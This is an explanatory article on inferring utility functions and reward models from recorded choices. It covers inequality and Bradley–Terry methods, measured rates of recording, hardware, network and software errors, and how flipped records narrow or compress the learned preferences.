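# Learning preferences from faulty records: how recording errors distort an inferred utility function and how to limit the damage

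## How a utility function is learned from recorded choices

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for the outcomes an agent prefers. The agent can be a person, a company or a computer program. Economists and decision analysts use these functions to predict what an agent will choose, and software designers use them to build programs that choose on a user's behalf. Analysts can't observe the numbers directly, so they infer them, often from records of past choices such as purchases, medical decisions, moves in a game or a driver's routes. Some of these records are wrong because someone noted the wrong thing, a file lost data or a transmission failed. The analyst then infers the utility function partly from choices the agent never made.

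The alternative is to ask people about their preferences, which is slow. In *Utilities as Random Variables*, Chajewska and Koller (2013) study prenatal testing, where a single outcome combines the type of test, the health of the fetus, a possible miscarriage and the prospect of a later pregnancy. Their domain had 108 distinct outcomes, or 66 after they simplified it, and interviewers covered about ten an hour, so even the simplified version would take more than six hours. Practitioners also told them that people tire after the first few questions and become much more likely to give inconsistent answers. Much of the appeal of learning from records is that the agent has already made the choices, so it doesn't have to answer questions.

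### From preference to estimate

An agent with preferences faces a situation and makes a choice. A person or a machine then stores a description of both, called the record. An analyst or a program estimates the agent's utility function from the records.

In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2012) defend mentalism, the view that preferences are real phenomena on a par with the electrons of physics, against behaviourism, the view that preferences merely redescribe behaviour. This dispute matters less for the treatment of faulty records than one might expect, because even a behaviourist wants the utility function to summarise what the agent did, and a false record adds something the agent did not do.

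A recording error is a difference between the record and what happened, introduced when the data are recorded, stored or transmitted. If the agent takes option A and the log shows option B, the log contains a recording error. A log that shows the right choice but the wrong odds also contains one. If the agent misreads the odds and picks the option it likes less, it has made a choice error, and a log that accurately reports that choice contains no recording error. Arithmetic mistakes made while estimating the utility function are not recording errors either.

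Two families of methods estimate a utility function from recorded choices. Inequality methods rule out every utility function that conflicts with even one recorded choice. Probability methods find the utility function that makes the recorded choices most likely, without ruling any out.

### Inequality methods

Suppose that the agent chose option a and rejected option b, and that it tries to get the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Writing u(s) for the utility of outcome s, the choice implies

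Σ P(s | a) · u(s) ≥ Σ P(s | b) · u(s).

The analyst knows the probabilities but not the utilities, so each record gives one linear inequality in the utilities, which rules out some utility functions. The feasible region is the set of utility functions that agree with every record.

*Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior* (Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit, 2001) is one origin of this approach in computer science. It uses decision trees, diagrams that branch at every choice and every chance event. *Learning Utility Functions by Imputing* (Hansen, Lok and Poulsen, 2005), a project report from Aalborg University, explains the method and compares it with FLUF, a 2004 successor that builds its inequalities in much the same way but uses a more compact diagram.

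Economists had a related idea decades earlier. Afriat's theorem, from the 1960s, concerns a buyer who repeatedly picks a bundle of goods within a budget. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) sets out, some utility function that always rises with more goods explains the purchases exactly when a certain set of inequalities has a solution. Let α_t be the prices at purchase t and β_t the bundle that the buyer took. The analyst needs a utility number φ_t and a positive number λ_t for every purchase, such that for every pair s and t

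φ_s ≤ φ_t + λ_t · α_t · (β_s − β_t).

The inequalities mean that bundle s can have higher utility than bundle t only if s would have cost more than t at the prices on the day the buyer chose t. If s would have cost less, the buyer could have afforded it but chose t instead, so s must have lower utility. When the inequalities have no solution, the records conflict, meaning that no acceptable utility function agrees with all of them and the feasible region is empty.

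A function that gives every outcome the same utility satisfies every inequality of the form "at least as good as", whatever the agent did. It isn't acceptable, because it can't predict which option the agent will choose. Hansen and colleagues exclude it by making the inequalities strict, so that the chosen option must be better than the rejected one. Nielsen and Jensen (2004), in *Learning a decision makers utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior*, point out that standard learning algorithms assume one utility function can account for all the observed behaviour. They consider this assumption rarely valid in practice, and warn that where it fails, existing methods may find only a trivial function.

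Records can also be incomplete. If a choice made today leads to another choice tomorrow, and no record shows what the agent would do tomorrow, the expected utility of today's option cannot be calculated exactly. Chajewska and colleagues handle this by computing an upper and a lower bound on the expected utility, and FLUF does the same. The inequality requires only that the upper bound for the chosen option exceed the lower bound for the rejected one. This avoids excluding the true utility function, but it leaves a larger feasible region and so a less precise answer.

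Most uses call for a single utility function, so the analyst has to pick a point in the region. Chajewska and colleagues assume that a probability distribution over utility functions is known in advance, and pick a high-probability function from the region. Chajewska and Koller show how such a distribution could be estimated from a database of utility functions from earlier interviews. They assume that the population falls into a few types of people with similar values, and estimate the average and spread for each type. FLUF doesn't need such a distribution. It fits the largest sphere into the region and takes its centre, which is the point furthest from the nearest boundary.

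### A running example

The example used from here on has three outcomes: best, middle and worst. By convention, the best has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) notes that multiplying all the utilities by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change any preference, so the analyst can choose the values at the two ends of the scale. Setting them to 0 and 1 also rules out the trivial function, which gives every outcome the same utility.

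The middle outcome has an unknown utility x. In truth x is 0.6, but the analyst does not know this. The agent repeatedly chooses between the middle outcome for sure and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The expected utility of the lottery is

p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p.

Decision analysts call this arrangement a standard gamble. If the agent takes the sure outcome, x is at least p, and if it takes the lottery, x is at most p. In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, Wang and Boutilier derive the same bounds from a user's yes or no answers to such questions, except that one of their inequalities is strict, which doesn't affect the estimate. The analyst has four records, all correct.

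| Record | p | Choice | Implication | Region so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | sure outcome | x ≥ 0.3 | 0.3 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | lottery | x ≤ 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.5 | sure outcome | x ≥ 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.8 | lottery | x ≤ 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.7 |

The feasible region runs from 0.5 to 0.7. Record 3 sets the lower bound and record 2 the upper, so the looser bounds from records 1 and 4 are redundant. With a single unknown, the largest sphere is the whole interval, and its centre is the midpoint, (0.5 + 0.7)/2 = 0.6. This estimate happens to equal the true value, but the records guarantee only that it is off by no more than 0.1. Even that holds only if every record is correct, since one false entry could shift a bound past the true value or leave the region empty.

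The region alone is enough for some decisions. Suppose a program has to choose for the agent between the middle outcome and a lottery with p = 0.4. Every value of x in the region exceeds 0.4, so the sure outcome is the right choice. At p = 0.65, the right choice depends on where x lies in the region. Wang and Boutilier recommend the decision with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the expected utility lost by not taking the best option. The sure outcome loses at most 0.15, when x is 0.5, while the lottery loses at most 0.05, when x is 0.7, so the program takes the lottery.

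Hui and Boutilier (2012), in *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, tested a procedure close to this simplified example on real people, using a PowerPoint toolbar that suggested ways to highlight a phrase. Participants in one group did ten highlighting tasks with a fixed version of the toolbar, which served as the sure outcome. They did another ten in which the best version appeared in a share p of the tasks and the worst in the rest, and then said which set they preferred. Each answer gave an upper or lower bound on the fixed version's utility, with p varied in steps of 0.1. Hui and Boutilier remark that the questions generally become harder to answer with confidence as the range of possible utilities shrinks. This is a problem because the choices that narrow the estimate most are between options the agent values almost equally.

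### Probability methods

An inequality gives a choice between near-equals the same authority as a choice between a prize and a disaster. A probability method treats the two differently. The usual model is Bradley–Terry, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Let Δ, the utility difference, be the utility of the first option minus that of the second. The agent then chooses the first option with probability

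P(first) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

At Δ = 0 the agent is equally likely to pick either option. It picks the first option 73 per cent of the time at Δ = 1 and 95 per cent of the time at Δ = 3. The probability never reaches 0 or 1.

To fit the model, the analyst takes a candidate utility function, works out the probability of each recorded choice under it, and multiplies the results. This treats the choices as independent of one another once the utilities are given. If Δᵢ is the utility of the option chosen in record i minus the utility of the option rejected there, the product is the likelihood

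L = Π 1 / (1 + e^(−Δᵢ)).

The estimate is the utility function that makes L largest. In practice, programs maximise log L = −Σ log(1 + e^(−Δᵢ)), which is easier to compute and is largest for the same utility function.

Utilities in the running example lie between 0 and 1, so no two differ by more than 1, and the formula would have the agent pick the best outcome over the worst only 73 per cent of the time. We can correct this by multiplying Δ by a scale factor σ that expresses how sharply the agent discriminates. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) does this for standard gambles, with a separate σ for each participant. The study again draws on a pair of bounds, the highest risk at which each participant was known to accept a gamble and the lowest at which the participant rejected it. It also notes that the conventional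 calculation from such gambles gives only a point estimate, with no measure of its error.

With σ = 10, the likelihood of x given the four records is

1/(1 + e^(−10(x − 0.3))) × 1/(1 + e^(−10(0.7 − x))) × 1/(1 + e^(−10(x − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + e^(−10(0.8 − x))).

The likelihood peaks at about x = 0.59, close to the midpoint of the feasible region, with a value of 0.45. At x = 0.4, which the inequalities exclude, it is still 0.18, so 0.4 is now less plausible but not impossible. Every record affects a probability estimate, including those that are redundant in an inequality method. Without record 4, for example, the peak would lie at about 0.61.

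However, the analyst cannot estimate σ from these four records. All of them agree with x = 0.6, so raising σ always raises the likelihood at that point, and no finite value is best. The analyst has to fix σ from other knowledge or gather more records, including some near the boundary in which the agent sometimes chooses one option and sometimes the other.

Developers of language models commonly fit reward models in this way. A reward model is trained on recorded preferences to score a language model's outputs, and developers use the scores to select among those outputs or to train the language model further. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the preferred answer's score minus the other's is the reward margin. The margin takes the place of Δ in the Bradley–Terry formula, and training adjusts the reward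 model's parameters to raise the joint likelihood of the recorded preferences. The scores are not limited to a scale from 0 to 1, so training can spread them as widely as the data warrant, and no separate σ is needed. Adding the same constant to both scores does not change the likelihood, because it depends only on the difference between them.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Many agents act in long sequences in which each action changes the situation for the next, as when a driver joins a motorway. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from sequences of states and actions. The reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each action in a state. The observer looks for a reward function that best explains the behaviour, usually assuming that the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time.

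Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), characterise the set of all reward functions for which a given way of behaving is optimal. This feasible region includes the trivial solution of zero reward everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal. Arora and Doshi, in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), count this ambiguity among the field's central difficulties, since many reward functions are compatible with a small set of observed sequences. Inverse reinforcement learning has nonetheless produced working systems. Arora and Doshi describe one case in which researchers learned an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight from recorded data, then used them to teach a remotely controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

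Arora and Doshi's formal definition of the problem requires the observer to see every sequence perfectly. They treat inaccurate and incomplete perception as an extension of the standard problem.

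## Where errors enter the records, and how often

A record passes through several people and machines before an analyst uses it. A person or sensor observes the choice, a form or interface records it, a disk stores it, a network carries it to another computer, and a program rearranges it into a training file. Hansen and colleagues, whose inequality methods allow for noise, cite faulty hardware and bad network transmission as possible causes of corrupted observations. Measured rates suggest that hardware and networks rarely corrupt data unnoticed. People who copy data by hand make many more errors, and one mistake in a program can spoil every record at once.

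An error can alter the recorded choice, the recorded situation (such as the odds of the lottery in the running example) or both. Errors can be uniform, meaning equally likely in every record, or concentrated, meaning more likely in some kinds of record than in others. Concentrated error can be mistaken for a preference. For example, if a clerk often records a choice of the lottery as a choice of the sure option, but seldom the reverse, the agent will look more cautious than it is.

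| Stage | Typical fault | What it alters | Usual pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human observer | Notes the wrong option, odds or price | Either or both | Concentrated by person, site and type of entry |
| Sensor | Misreads a position, quantity or action | Either or both | Concentrated where conditions are difficult |
| Interface | Stores the option that the agent did not choose | Choice | Uniform if it strikes at random, concentrated if it depends on the device or layout |
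| Storage and processors | Change or drop data | Either or both, but mostly the situation | Concentrated on faulty machines |
| Network | Loses or alters packets | Either or both, but mostly the situation | Concentrated on faulty routes |
| Software: swapped columns or reversed sign | Turns preferences round | Choice | Uniform within the affected files |
| Software: faulty merge | Attaches choices to the wrong situations | The match between the two | Concentrated after the point where the files slip |

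Nearly all the measured error rates come from outside preference data, mainly clinical research, data centres and scientific networks. They give a sense of scale, but an analyst cannot simply use one as the flip rate (ε), the probability that the record of a choice between two options shows the wrong option.

### Observers and sensors

Clinical researchers have studied human recording errors for decades because their staff copy so much information from patients' notes into databases. In *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023) gathered 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008, pooled the error rates after removing outliers, and compared four methods. In record abstraction, someone reads a patient's notes and picks out the facts the study needs. In optical scanning, software reads a paper form. In single entry, one person types in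 the contents of a structured form. In double entry, two people type them in independently and a third settles any differences.

The rates below are per field, where a field is a single item such as a date or a dose. The last column is calculated for a record with ten fields, assuming that errors in different fields are independent.

| Method | Pooled error rate per field | Lowest and highest rates | Ten-field records with an error |
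|---|---|---|---|
| Record abstraction | 6.57% | 0.70% to 27.84% | 49% |
| Optical scanning | 0.74% | 0.02% to 3.58% | 7% |
| Single entry | 0.29% | 0.04% to 6.50% | 3% |
| Double entry | 0.14% | 0.04% to 0.33% | 1% |

Much of the gap probably arises because an abstractor has to find and interpret the right fact, while a typist only has to copy what is on the form. In preference data, a researcher who works out from case notes which treatment a patient preferred is doing abstraction, and one who types up ticked boxes is doing entry.

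Most of the papers reported an error rate alongside other results, and very few were controlled comparisons. Garza and colleagues suspect that low rates are more likely to be published. Differences in counting rules alone can change a rate by a factor of two or more, since one team may count a date as wrong if it is off by one day while another allows several days. The review stops at 2008, when electronic data capture was replacing paper forms, and Garza and colleagues think on-screen checks would now reduce abstraction errors in particular.

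Even the lower rates matter for a method that treats every record as correct. If typists get the choice wrong in 0.29 per cent of records, a file of 1,000 choices has only about a 5 per cent chance of containing no wrong ones. With double entry, that chance rises to about 25 per cent. When there are only two options, any wrong but valid entry in the choice field flips the recorded choice.

The error rate also depends on the type of information. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites an estimated error rate of roughly 30 per cent when one person extracts data from journal articles, regardless of experience. That estimate counts any small discrepancy as an error, so it isn't comparable with the clinical rates. The paper also reports pilot data in which errors were most common in numerical results. If the pattern holds for records of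 choices, observers will get odds, prices and quantities wrong more often than the choice itself, and most of their errors will be in the record of the situation.

Errors can also cluster by place and by participant. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* gives double-entry results for four study sites that used the same system. Comparing the two typists' versions led to corrections in 2.12 per cent of the data items at Dioro, about 140 times the rate at Gambissara (0.015 per cent). At a third site, Dangassa, the check found 23,099 errors among 1,492 participants, an average of more than 15 each. Only 44 per cent of the participants' files contained an error, whereas almost all would have if the errors had fallen at random. Double entry misses any item that both typists got wrong in the same way.

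The last column of the table assumes that errors are independent. If they cluster instead, fewer records are wrong than the column implies, but each faulty record contains several errors. In a study of preferences, most of the faulty records could describe people at one site, whose estimated utilities would then be the most distorted, and a single average error rate would not show this.

Sensors replace the human observer when an agent drives, flies or moves around a shop. Their error rates depend so heavily on the device and the setting that a general figure would mean little. A satellite receiver may place a car on a road parallel to the one the driver took, so the record shows the wrong choice. These errors are concentrated where roads run close together or buildings block the signal. A thermometer that reads two degrees high misrecords the situation in which someone chose to switch on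 the heating. This error is uniform across readings, but it doesn't average out because it is always in the same direction.

### Interfaces and whether people notice a swap

An interface can record the wrong option even when the agent makes no mistake. Designers of comparison tasks often shuffle which option appears on the left, so that a habit of clicking on one side doesn't distort the results. The software then has to translate "left" back into the option that appeared there. If it uses the wrong shuffle, it will translate about half the clicks wrongly, and the records for that session will be no more informative than coin tosses. If a fault affects only one version of a phone app, the errors will be concentrated among the people who use that version.

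No general rate exists for these faults. The agent might catch them, for instance if the interface displayed the stored choice and asked for confirmation. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested something close to this. Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online service that supplies research participants, and gave each 20 pairs of answers written by an AI assistant, taken from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences published by the AI company Anthropic. For each pair, participants read the conversation so far and selected the better answer.

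For half of the comparisons, a second page then showed the selected answer alone and asked the participant to justify the choice. On four of these pages per person, Wu showed the rejected answer under a heading that described it as the participant's choice. The page had no A or B label and did not show the other answer, so participants could rely only on memory.

Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps. The other 91 per cent went undetected (95 per cent confidence interval: 86.2 to 94.2 per cent). Thirty-nine of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps, so all 18 detections came from the other 11.

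Their written justifications suggest more than one reason why they did not report the substitution. In 42 cases, participants defended the substituted answer using details that only it contained. One participant had chosen an answer that used the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the "morning star", but was shown an answer that called Lucifer itself a planet and praised it as specific and accurate. In another 69 cases, participants described the answer they had selected and did not mention that the page displayed a different one. The other 71 justifications were too vague to match to either answer. A reader could have found the mismatch in the 69 cases by comparing the justifications with the displayed answers, but annotators in ordinary preference collection usually don't write justifications.

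The experiment shows that people seldom catch a swapped record. It does not measure how often swaps occur, because Wu made every one of them on purpose. The undetected share might be lower in professional work, where annotation tools often keep both answers on screen. Wu adds that asking for a justification could have raised detection by making people read more closely, or lowered it by making them feel obliged to produce an answer. Still, showing people one stored choice and relying on them to report errors looks like a weak safeguard.

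An analyst can't get a flip rate from disagreement between annotators either. Wu's participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels on only 56.1 per cent of comparisons. Some of that disagreement may come from recording errors, but differences in taste and careless reading would also cause disagreement.

### Storage and processors

Hardware can damage a record after an interface has stored it. Disks sometimes return different data from what a program wrote, and processors sometimes miscalculate. Meta (2025) calls it silent data corruption when hardware miscomputes without leaving a detectable trace and applications then use the wrong result.

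*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) summarises two large studies of stored data. In 2007 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, wrote about 97 petabytes to 3,000 machines over six months and found 128 megabytes permanently corrupted, or about 1.2 bytes per billion. At that rate, a 1,000-byte record has at most about a one in 800,000 chance of being corrupted, whereas a typist doing single entry gets about one field in 345 wrong. The second study, by the storage company NetApp, followed 1.53 million disk drives for 41 months and recorded over 400,000 cases of data failing an integrity check. The disk controllers missed 30,000 of these, which only a later sweep through the stored data found.

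Both studies found that errors were concentrated in certain hardware. The CERN team detected 500 errors on 100 machines, whereas 500 errors distributed at random across 3,000 machines would have affected about 460 of them. In the NetApp study, cheaper "nearline" drives corrupted data at ten times the rate of enterprise drives.

Processor faults are even more concentrated. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate from Google's data centres that about 1,000 chips per million silently produce wrong results because of manufacturing defects. The figure ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms, and they consider these lower bounds because the tests miss some bad chips. Meta's estimate, which *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* also cites, is similar, at about one machine in 1,000.

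The defective chips err repeatedly. In tests of two platforms, the median rate was about one incorrect output per 1,200 hours of checking. Mitra and colleagues found a similar rate in chips designed for machine learning when they inserted checks into real training jobs. Testing before deployment caught only 12 per cent of the defective machines on one widely used platform, so most were found after they had begun real work. Errors will be spread almost evenly across customers if a company sends each customer's records to a random machine, but they will be concentrated in one region if the company sends all of that region's records to the same machines and some of those are defective.

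In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent circuit faults in a data-centre graphics processor, running 63 small test programs for over three million simulator hours. Only 1.01 per cent of the silent corruptions produced an infinite value or the code for "not a number", which a program could reject automatically. The rest produced finite numbers, though some could still be far outside the plausible range. The memory addresses of the corrupted values also followed a periodic pattern, so the errors were not spread evenly even within one chip.

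Hardware can also make records disappear. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) traces missing database files to a processor that sometimes calculated the size of a non-empty file as zero, which caused the decompression program to skip the file. Under an inequality method, a missing record leaves the feasible region larger but does not attribute to the agent a choice it never made. Missing records can still distort the estimate from a probability method if the lost choices differ systematically from those that remain.

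Physical corruption is much more likely to alter the situation than the choice, because the description of the situation takes up more space. Each answer in Wu's experiment had between 50 and 500 characters, and the conversation before it could run to almost 1,000. The choice can be stored in one character. If a fault changes one character at random in a record with 1,000 characters of text, it will change the choice about once in 1,000 times. Some datasets have no separate character for the choice, and instead put the preferred answer in a column headed "chosen" and the other in one headed "rejected". Damage to the text can then change the recorded answers, but the choice is reversed only if the answers swap columns.

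### Networks

Networks break data into packets and attach a checksum to each, a short number calculated from the contents. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the packet if the results differ. Under TCP, the protocol that carries most file transfers, the sender then resends the packet, so a lost packet usually causes a delay rather than an error. Some logging systems use UDP, a simpler protocol that doesn't resend anything, so a lost packet can mean a lost record. Long records are more likely to go missing because they need more packets.

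Altered packets cause more trouble because some pass the check. *When the CRC and TCP Checksum Disagree* (Stone and Partridge, 2000) found that between one packet in 1,100 and one in 32,000 of the internet traffic it examined failed the TCP checksum, although a stronger check on each link should already have removed nearly all the bad ones. The paper estimates that the TCP checksum would miss an error in roughly one packet in 16 million to one in 10 billion. The errors were far from random, and their causes included faulty memory and bugs in network software.

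The Ethernet checksum protects a packet on each link, but not inside the switches that pass packets between computers. A switch recalculates the checksum before it sends a packet on, so a packet that it has damaged internally can leave with a valid one. *How both TCP and Ethernet checksums fail* (Jones, 2015) describes an incident at Twitter in which a faulty switch appears to have corrupted packets this way. At least one of them apparently also passed the TCP check and put bad data into a cache, a temporary store that other programs read from. Engineers replaced the switch, but the errors continued until they cleared the cache. Jones later added that a bug in the operating system had contributed. One bad transmission can therefore give an analyst many false readings.

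More recent figures concern whole files. *Big Data, Transmission Errors, and the Internet*, by Shannigrahi and Partridge, cites a study of four years of transfers on the Energy Sciences Network, which serves American research laboratories. One transfer in 121 delivered a file that did not match the original. The systems detected these failures by comparing a checksum for the whole file. Without that comparison, they would have accepted the damaged files as sound.

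Shannigrahi and Partridge also estimate how often a whole-file check would miss an error. A typical 32-bit check misses about one random error in 4.3 billion. If one transfer in 121 produces a bad file, about one in 520 billion would produce a bad file that the check misses. They note that a single busy server can deliver 44 billion files a year, so it would send one such file roughly every 12 years. A preference dataset has far fewer files, so with a whole-file check, undetected transmission errors should be a negligible source of false choices.

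Without that check, whether an error is detected depends on the form of the damage. The TCP checksum adds up the data in 16-bit pieces, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Shannigrahi and Partridge point out that it therefore fails to detect data that have changed places. If a compact record lists the chosen option's code first and the rejected option's code second, a fault that swapped two 16-bit codes would reverse the preference, and the checksum would still match.

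### Software

A software fault has no natural rate per field or per packet, because the program runs the same wrong instruction on every record. If a program swaps the "chosen" and "rejected" columns in a file, the flip rate in that file is 1. Combining that file with four correct files of the same size gives an overall rate of 0.2, but all the false records are in one part of the dataset. A reversed sign has the same effect when a program converts ratings into preferences, for example if one team uses 1 for the best answer and another uses 5.

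Faulty merges are harder to recognise. Suppose one file lists situations, another lists the choices made in them, and the second has lost a row. A program that joins the files line by line will attach every later choice to the situation before the one it belongs to. These situations and choices all occurred, but they are paired wrongly. With two options in random order, about half of the misplaced choices will still be right by chance.

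Wu reports a related fault in another experiment from the same paper, which tested how language models respond to pressure to change their preferences. The program was meant to tell each model which answer it had picked, then urge it to reconsider. In the first run, which covered two of the 15 models, a coding error made the program misstate the model's answer, so the label for that condition described a situation those two models had not faced. Wu corrected the program for the other 13 models and based the summary result on them alone.

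*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes the best-known sign reversal in preference learning. Researchers at OpenAI were training GPT-2, an early language model, to write text that people would rate highly. While reorganising the code, they introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text that the reward model scored lowest. They would normally have expected gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of a penalty meant to keep the model close to its original style, so the output remained fluent. Human raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

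In that case the human preference records were correct, but the training program used the scores learned from them incorrectly. This was not strictly a recording error, though reversing every recorded preference would have pushed training in the same direction. The fault was easy to find because the output was so blatant. Reversing only a tenth of the records would have been much harder to notice.

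UltraFeedback had a fault in its stored data. It is a public dataset of answers by various language models to about 64,000 prompts, with ratings and written critiques by OpenAI's GPT-4, so the preferences it records are those of GPT-4 as a judge. In 2023 staff at Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, sorted the answers by overall score and noticed poor ones at the top. According to the documentation for Argilla's language model Notus, the critiques of these answers were highly negative, but their overall score was usually 10, the maximum.

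Estimates of the damage differ widely. Wu writes that the corrected ratings favoured a different answer in nearly half of all examples, and that the bug was found only by manual inspection, months after release. Argilla's documentation also gives a figure of about half, but this measures a broader change, in which its staff replaced the overall score with the average of GPT-4's separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. The two methods can favour different answers even where neither contains an error, so the figure probably overstates the effect of the bug. Argilla had narrowed the faulty examples to about 2,000, or some 3 per cent of the prompts. These errors were highly concentrated in answers that the judge had condemned, which were given top scores.

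## How wrong records distort the learned utility function

The damage from a false record depends on whether the analyst uses an inequality method or a probability method. In all the cases below, nobody checks the records, and the model does not allow for errors.

### Errors that conflict and errors that do not

In the running example, four correct records place x, the utility of the middle outcome, between 0.5 and 0.7. The true value is 0.6. A fifth record is wrong: at p = 0.9 the agent took the lottery, but the log shows the sure outcome. This record implies that x is at least 0.9, while record 2 implies that it is at most 0.7. No value satisfies both, so the region is empty and the method returns no estimate, but the analyst at least learns that something is wrong.

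Suppose instead that the error occurs at p = 0.65. As before, the agent took the lottery, because 0.65 exceeds 0.6, but the log records the sure outcome. The region shrinks to between 0.65 and 0.7, which excludes the true value. The region isn't empty, so there is no conflict. The estimate moves from 0.6 to 0.675. Half the width of the region, which the analyst takes as the largest possible error, falls from 0.1 to 0.025, while the actual error rises from zero to 0.075.

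This can change what a program does for the agent. With the correct records, a program choosing between the sure outcome and a lottery at p = 0.65 takes the lottery, because the lottery has the smaller maximum regret. With the false record, every value left in the region makes the sure outcome at least as good as the lottery. The program therefore takes the sure outcome, with an apparent maximum regret of zero, and the agent loses 0.05 in expected utility.

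A reversed choice causes a conflict here only if p lies outside the region that the correct records leave. If the values of p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, one reversal in five would fall inside the region and go unnoticed. The share is much higher when a program selects values of p to narrow the region, because it then tests only values inside it. After the false record at 0.65, such a program would next test 0.675, the middle of what remains. The agent would truthfully take the lottery, and the region would shrink to between 0.65 and 0.675. Ten correct answers like this would leave a region just above 0.65 and less than 0.0001 wide, without any conflict with the false record.

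A reversed record can also change an inferred ranking without creating a contradiction. *Uncovering Utility Functions from Observed Outcomes* (Grześkiewicz, 2025) describes the contradiction that economists look for in purchase data, a cycle in which a buyer prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. Suppose a buyer really ranks three goods in the order a, b, c, and the analyst has one record for each pair. Reversing the record for a and c creates a cycle. Reversing the one for a and b gives the consistent ranking b, a, c, and reversing the one for b and c gives a, c, b, so the analyst can detect only one of the three possible errors. With ten goods and one record for each of the 45 pairs, reversing any one of the nine pairs of neighbours in the ranking creates no cycle.

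Checking for conflict therefore catches gross errors but misses errors between options of similar value. A false record can only remove values from the region, so any values that remain are ones the correct records also allow. In the running example, no number of unnoticed errors could push the estimate below 0.5 or above 0.7. The correct records set these limits, so the limits are looser when those records allow a wider range. If record 1, which allows anything from 0.3 to 1, were the only correct record, the false record at p = 0.9 would cause no conflict and would move the estimate to 0.95. With many unknown utilities, some outcomes may appear in only one record, and then no other record can contradict it.

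One reversed choice rules out the true utility function, whether or not it conflicts with other records, unless the agent was indifferent. At the error rate of single data entry, the true function would fit all of 1,000 records only about one time in 20. *Learning from Stochastically Revealed Preference*, by Birge, Li and Sun, studies a related problem in which a share δ of purchases come from customers with arbitrary other preferences. Each purchase is the best choice under some utility function, so none looks wrong by itself, but no single function may explain them all. The main group's utility function is guaranteed to explain only a share 1 − δ of new purchases on average, so an analyst who requires a function to fit every record is likely to reject the right one.

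Errors in the recorded odds have less predictable effects. An error does no harm when it loosens a bound, but it can exclude the true value when it tightens one. If a typist enters 0.03 instead of 0.3 in record 1, the record implies only that x is at least 0.03, which is true and leaves the region unchanged. If the typist enters 0.07 instead of 0.7 in record 2, the record implies that x is at most 0.07, which conflicts with records 1 and 3. If record 3 shows 0.65 instead of 0.5, the error has the same effect as the unnoticed reversal above.

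### Compressed differences

A probability method gives every choice some probability, so it never reports a conflict. With σ = 10, the four correct records put the estimate at about 0.59. The false record at p = 0.65 moves it to about 0.67, close to the inequality method's 0.675. With the false record at p = 0.9, which would have stopped an inequality method, the program still returns an estimate, about 0.74, so the more blatant error distorts the estimate more here.

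With a large number of records, single errors matter less than the flip rate ε. Let s be the probability that the agent chooses the first of two options. A record shows the first option if the agent chose it and the record is right, or if the agent chose the second and the record is wrong. The probability that a record shows the first option is therefore

(1 − ε)s + ε(1 − s) = ε + (1 − 2ε)s.

An analyst who ignores the errors mistakes this probability, q, for the agent's own choice probability. The Bradley–Terry model converts q into a utility difference of ln(q / (1 − q)). At ε = 0.10 and a true difference of 1, s is 0.731 and q is 0.685, so the learned difference is 0.78. At a true difference of 4, s is 0.982 and q is 0.886, so the learned difference is 2.05. Even if the agent always chose the first option, q would be only 0.9, so no learned difference can exceed ln 9, or about 2.20.

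| True difference | Learned at ε = 0.01 | Learned at ε = 0.10 | Learned at ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 1.42 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 3.56 | 2.05 | 1.32 |
| 6 | 4.38 | 2.18 | 1.38 |
| Upper limit | 4.60 | 2.20 | 1.39 |

The estimates approach these values as the number of records grows, so collecting more data doesn't remove the compression. An analyst who knows the flip rate can undo it.

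As long as ε is below one half, q rises whenever s rises, and it exceeds one half exactly when s does. Uniform flips therefore leave the preferred option in each pair unchanged. An analyst who needs only that order can still recover it with enough records. For two options of nearly equal value, this takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many records as it would without flips, or 1.56 times as many at ε = 0.10.

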